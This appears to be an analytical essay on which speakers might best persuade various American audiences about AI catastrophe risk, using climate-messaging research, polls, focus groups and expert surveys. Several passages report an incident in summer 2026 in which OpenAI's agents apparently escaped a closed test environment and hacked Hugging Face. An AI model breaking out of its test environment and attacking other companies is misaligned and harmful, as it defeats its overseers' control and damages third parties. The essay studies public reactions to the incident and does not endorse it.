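| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all traits | 1.32 | 0.28 |

People trust AI scientists less than climate scientists, but the gap in trust between liberals and conservatives is about a fifth as large for AI scientists. Climate campaigners looked for Republicans and soldiers as messengers largely because conservatives distrusted climate scientists, and that reason is much weaker for AI.

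The survey has two limitations as a guide to late 2026. It predates Democrats overtaking Republicans in concern about AI, so the ideological gap may have changed. The term "AI scientists" also covers both people who build AI systems and people who warn about them. Respondents rated AI scientists lowest on unintended consequences, but someone who gave them a low mark there may have agreed with the warnings of scientists such as Hinton.

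AI researchers may also inherit some of the distrust of scientists in general. *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* (Schulman, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) reports that average trust is stable nationally but partisan polarization is growing. *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States* (Dolan, 2025) reports that conservatives trust scientists less in a wide range of fields, including some with little connection to politics, despite targeted attempts to close the gap. The Survey Center on American Life (2023) found that white evangelicals had the least confidence in scientists of any group in its survey, at 52%, compared with 79% of secular Americans.

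### Tests of AI warnings

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to hear the same warning of AI catastrophe from different speakers. The closest study is *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the commercial research firm Engagious. It describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a message.

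In July 2026 the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a closed test environment that summer and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect but gives no figures.

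The comparison is suggestive at best. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two scripts, and the August script differed in other ways. For example, it acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a more popular one that AI is dehumanizing. Engagious also tested the three men together, so conservatives might have believed Musk, a former Trump adviser, if they had heard him alone.

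In an Institute for Family Studies poll, 60% of voters agreed with Pope Leo's statement that AI developers should use moral judgment. The researchers removed the speakers' names, so the poll didn't measure his authority. It shows only that people support an idea few would object to, which isn't a warning of catastrophe.

The same survey of nearly 6,200 people, most of them in six states, included a randomized experiment. Researchers told each respondent that the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district held a certain position on AI, then asked whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Trump voters strongly favored Republican candidates who would regulate AI companies, and Kamala Harris's voters strongly favored Democrats who would. A Republican politician may therefore be able to criticize the AI industry without being voted out of office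 the way Bob Inglis was. But one of the positions was liability for harm to children, which is easier to support than limits on superintelligence. People are also poor at predicting what would change their vote.

Another experiment attributed messages about AI's effects on the environment to either a scientist or a journalist, and the source made hardly any difference.

A long explanation may matter more than who gives it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and two-sided discussion at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of the people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described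 experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

Like the lectures at evangelical colleges, the event had no comparison group. The audience had also chosen to attend and was already unusually worried. But newcomers and experts differed as one would expect if people learned something from the event.

### Are the skeptics the same people?

Climate skeptics are overwhelmingly Republican, but people who doubt that AI could be catastrophic are not. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 72% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats did not blame human pollution for warming. In Politico's poll, 39% of Trump voters and 28% of Harris voters did not see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. If the two sides are equally large, and we leave out everyone else, the share of skeptics on the Republican side is:

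climate: 72 / (72 + 10) ≈ 88%

AI: 39 / (39 + 28) ≈ 58%

The comparison is rough because the climate question is about a cause, the AI question is about a future disaster, and both figures count unsure people as skeptics. Still, a campaign that chose every speaker to suit conservatives would choose the wrong speakers for about four in ten people who doubt an AI catastrophe.

Doubters may not be the most important audience either. Far more voters consider human extinction from AI likely than name AI as a top issue, and people who already believe a warning don't need a more credible speaker to repeat it. They may need a reason to think that action is possible, or that others care too. Most climate experiments on messengers measured belief or concern rather than priority, but in Cole's study, people gave climate change a higher priority when they learned that most of their own party did. It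 is reasonable to infer that accurate news about other Republicans' support for AI rules would do more to make AI a priority for a worried Republican than another warning from Bannon.

Religious belief may also explain some skepticism about warnings of AI risk, as it does for climate change. Americans who read that God controls the Earth's future became less concerned about the climate. Someone who firmly holds that belief has even more reason to dismiss predictions of human extinction, whoever makes them. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI, but if it is true, a pastor who can address the belief would be a better messenger for these people than a scientist or a general.

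### Would one party's warnings repel the other?

The climate evidence suggests that some Republicans would become more skeptical of warnings about AI if Democrats became the main people giving them. Merkley and Stecula found that a single message had only a small effect, but cues from party leaders probably have the most influence while voters are still learning where the parties stand, as many are with AI.

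The evidence on AI is mixed. Trump's "hoax" posts have had little visible effect on Republicans' support for regulation, but his enthusiasm for AI may be influencing them. Axios (2026) reports that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI over the previous year, and suggests that Trump may be reassuring Republicans.

Republican leadership on the issue would also risk losing Democrats' support. Democrats' support for climate policies fell when Republicans proposed them. If Bannon became the best-known opponent of superintelligence, some liberals might be reluctant to oppose it too. Campaigners worried about backlash should therefore avoid tying the issue to either party.

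Speakers from outside politics can also end up in a party dispute, as Pope Francis did over climate change. PBS News describes Leo's encyclical as another source of conflict with the Trump administration, which has worked to deregulate AI. Conservative Catholics may again have to choose between the pope and their party. They might side with Leo more often than they did with Francis, since many Republicans already want AI rules, but that is a guess. No one seems to have surveyed opinion before and after Leo's encyclical, as researchers did for *Laudato si'*.

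### Confession or advertisement?

A chief executive who warns that his own product could kill everyone seems to be speaking against his interest. The warning invites regulation and lawsuits and may frighten customers. But it also implies that his company has built something powerful, which investors and recruits may find attractive. A large company may also find safety rules easier to meet than its smaller rivals do.

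These motives lower the likelihood ratio of his warning. If people think he would warn them almost as readily without a real danger, because a warning is good publicity, his warning is no more informative than a Democratic senator's warning about climate change. An engineer who resigns in protest is more like the Republican senator, because resigning makes little sense unless the danger is real.

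An executive's warning can also look self-serving when it comes with a request that would benefit the company. Willison reports that in the summer of 2026 Amodei warned about authoritarian governments building models more powerful than American ones, and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the output of a competitor's model. Such a crackdown might reduce misuse, but it would also protect Anthropic's business.

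Actions that require a sacrifice should persuade people more than statements do. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A pause costs a company money and delays its work. But OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked other companies, when it needed to show that it was taking the matter seriously.

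The employees' letter falls somewhere between a statement and a sacrifice. OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, so its staff probably risked little by signing. The 267 people who withheld their names may have thought they faced a risk, but readers can't check who they are. Employees who resign give stronger evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo told reporters in 2024 that he left OpenAI because he had lost hope it would act responsibly, according to The Spokesman-Review.

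Distrust of AI companies may explain why the executives' warnings failed with the conservatives in Engagious' focus groups, but so few groups can't establish that. The safest inference is that executives are poor messengers for conservative audiences and tolerable ones for liberals, who need less persuading.

### Would an admiral encourage a race?

In Bolsen's experiment, military leaders made people more likely to see climate change as a security threat but did not clearly raise support for climate policy. The same effect could do harm with AI. A listener who hears only that an admiral considers AI a security threat could conclude that the country should be careful with AI because it might escape control, or that the country should hurry to build it before China does.

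Some conservatives already think about AI in terms of China. In the dial tests, conservatives worried more than liberals that other countries would get advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some of the men feared that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Yet most of those men supported a binding international agreement, so fear of a rival can also lead people to favor a treaty. Voters lean slightly toward winning the race. In the Institute for Family Studies poll, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed that the country must do everything it can to help its companies win. The statement came from David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, but the poll did not name him.

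No experiment has tested how a soldier's warning about AI affects these opinions. A vague warning would probably raise support for chip export controls and perhaps for faster development, and a speaker who asked for an agreement with China would probably avoid some of that. Mullen signed a call for a ban, which leaves little doubt about what he wants, but adding a name to a long list is different from giving a speech. Researchers could test this by attributing the same warning to either an admiral or a scientist, mentioning China in half of the versions, and asking people about slowing down, export controls, military AI and a treaty. Asking only how worried people were would not show whether the warning had raised support for export controls or faster development.

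### Broad coalitions and hand-picked speakers

Broad coalitions have a clear advantage over any single speaker, because Bannon and Rice are hard to dismiss as members of the same party. Several of the same people also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, along with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the economist Daron Acemoglu, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Some of America's biggest ideological enemies just signed the same AI declaration*. In Cole's experiment, people gave climate change the highest priority when both parties did.

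The number of signatories matters less than whether they reached their opinions independently. Suppose each signature has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a listener starts at 40%. Five independent signatures would multiply the odds by about 7.6:

0.67 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 5.1, or 84%

If one organizer recruited all five with the same briefing, the listener might reasonably count them as a single witness and raise their estimate only to 50%. Opponents can easily make that argument about the 2025 statement, since one institute organized it. Musk, who runs an AI company, was an early supporter of the institute. The institute also funds the publisher of Transformer, which disclosed this when it covered the statement. This doesn't make Mullen or Beck insincere, but a listener who suspects that campaigners picked each speaker to fill a role will discount them all.

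People with little in common can usually agree only on something vague. The Pro-Human AI Declaration calls for human values to remain central as AI develops, which commits its signatories to little. The company employees asked for a way to slow or stop AI development without agreeing on when to use it. The Statement on Superintelligence is more specific and shows that a varied group can sometimes accept a strong demand. But it doesn't explain the danger, and its signatories might give quite different explanations.

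Choosing speakers by audience makes this worse. If an admiral talks to conservatives about China and a senator talks to liberals about billionaires, each group may end up worried about something other than loss of control. Recordings also spread beyond their intended audience, and someone who hears both versions might conclude that the campaigners will say whatever works.

Expertise is the other argument against matching speakers to audiences. On AI, the public trusts researchers more than company heads or politicians, and trust in researchers varies little with ideology. A broadcaster can repeat that AI agents broke out of a test environment but, unlike Hinton, probably can't tell a listener why the engineers didn't see it coming.

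However, AI experts agree less about the danger of AI than climate scientists do about climate change. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, at 26.8%, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. Some experts who didn't choose dangerous capabilities may still fear a catastrophe, either after 2030 or under another heading, such as the centralization of power (23.5%). But nobody can truthfully tell the public that 97% of experts agree on the danger, as campaigners do for climate change. A scientist who warns about AI knows more about the subject than an admiral does, but represents a smaller share of the profession than a climate scientist does.

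### Candidate messengers by audience

The table matches each audience with the speakers who seem most plausible. These matches are inferences from climate studies, and no randomized study has tested any of these speakers on AI catastrophe.

| Audience | Candidate messengers | Climate evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Trump supporters | Several conservative broadcasters and officials together | News that many Republicans had changed position seemed to move opinion, while supportive cues from individual Republicans did not (Tesler; Merkley and Stecula) | Trump calls the warning a hoax, so they may look disloyal |
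| Other Republicans | Republican governors and senators | Republican corrections beat Democratic ones by 1.1 points out of 10 among Republicans (Benegal and Scruggs) | They mostly talk about jobs and children, not catastrophe |
| Security-minded conservatives | Retired officers | Generals raised the perceived security threat, but a soldier did no better than a scientist (Bolsen; Motta) | They may increase support for a race with China |
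| White evangelicals | Pastors, or an evangelical AI researcher | Belief in warming rose from 51% to 87% at one college after a lecture | The study had no control group, and shared faith may not have been the cause |
| Catholics | Pope Leo and parish priests | Conservatives who knew of Francis's encyclical were less concerned (Li) | Commentators and politicians will interpret his message |
| Democrats | Scientists and former employees of AI companies | Democrats changed almost as much as Republicans in areas that received conservative ads (Goldberg) | Most already agree, and their enthusiasm could give the issue a party label |
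| People who avoid politics | Friends, family and nonpolitical video creators | Creators shifted policy views by about 0.1 standard deviations over several months (Chmel) | The effect weakened within months, and these speakers know little about AI |

The last group of speakers has the highest trust ratings in Edelman's survey, but a campaign can't recruit people's relatives and can only give them something worth repeating. The Hugging Face incident had that quality in the focus groups, where people who had just learned of it began comparing it to *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.
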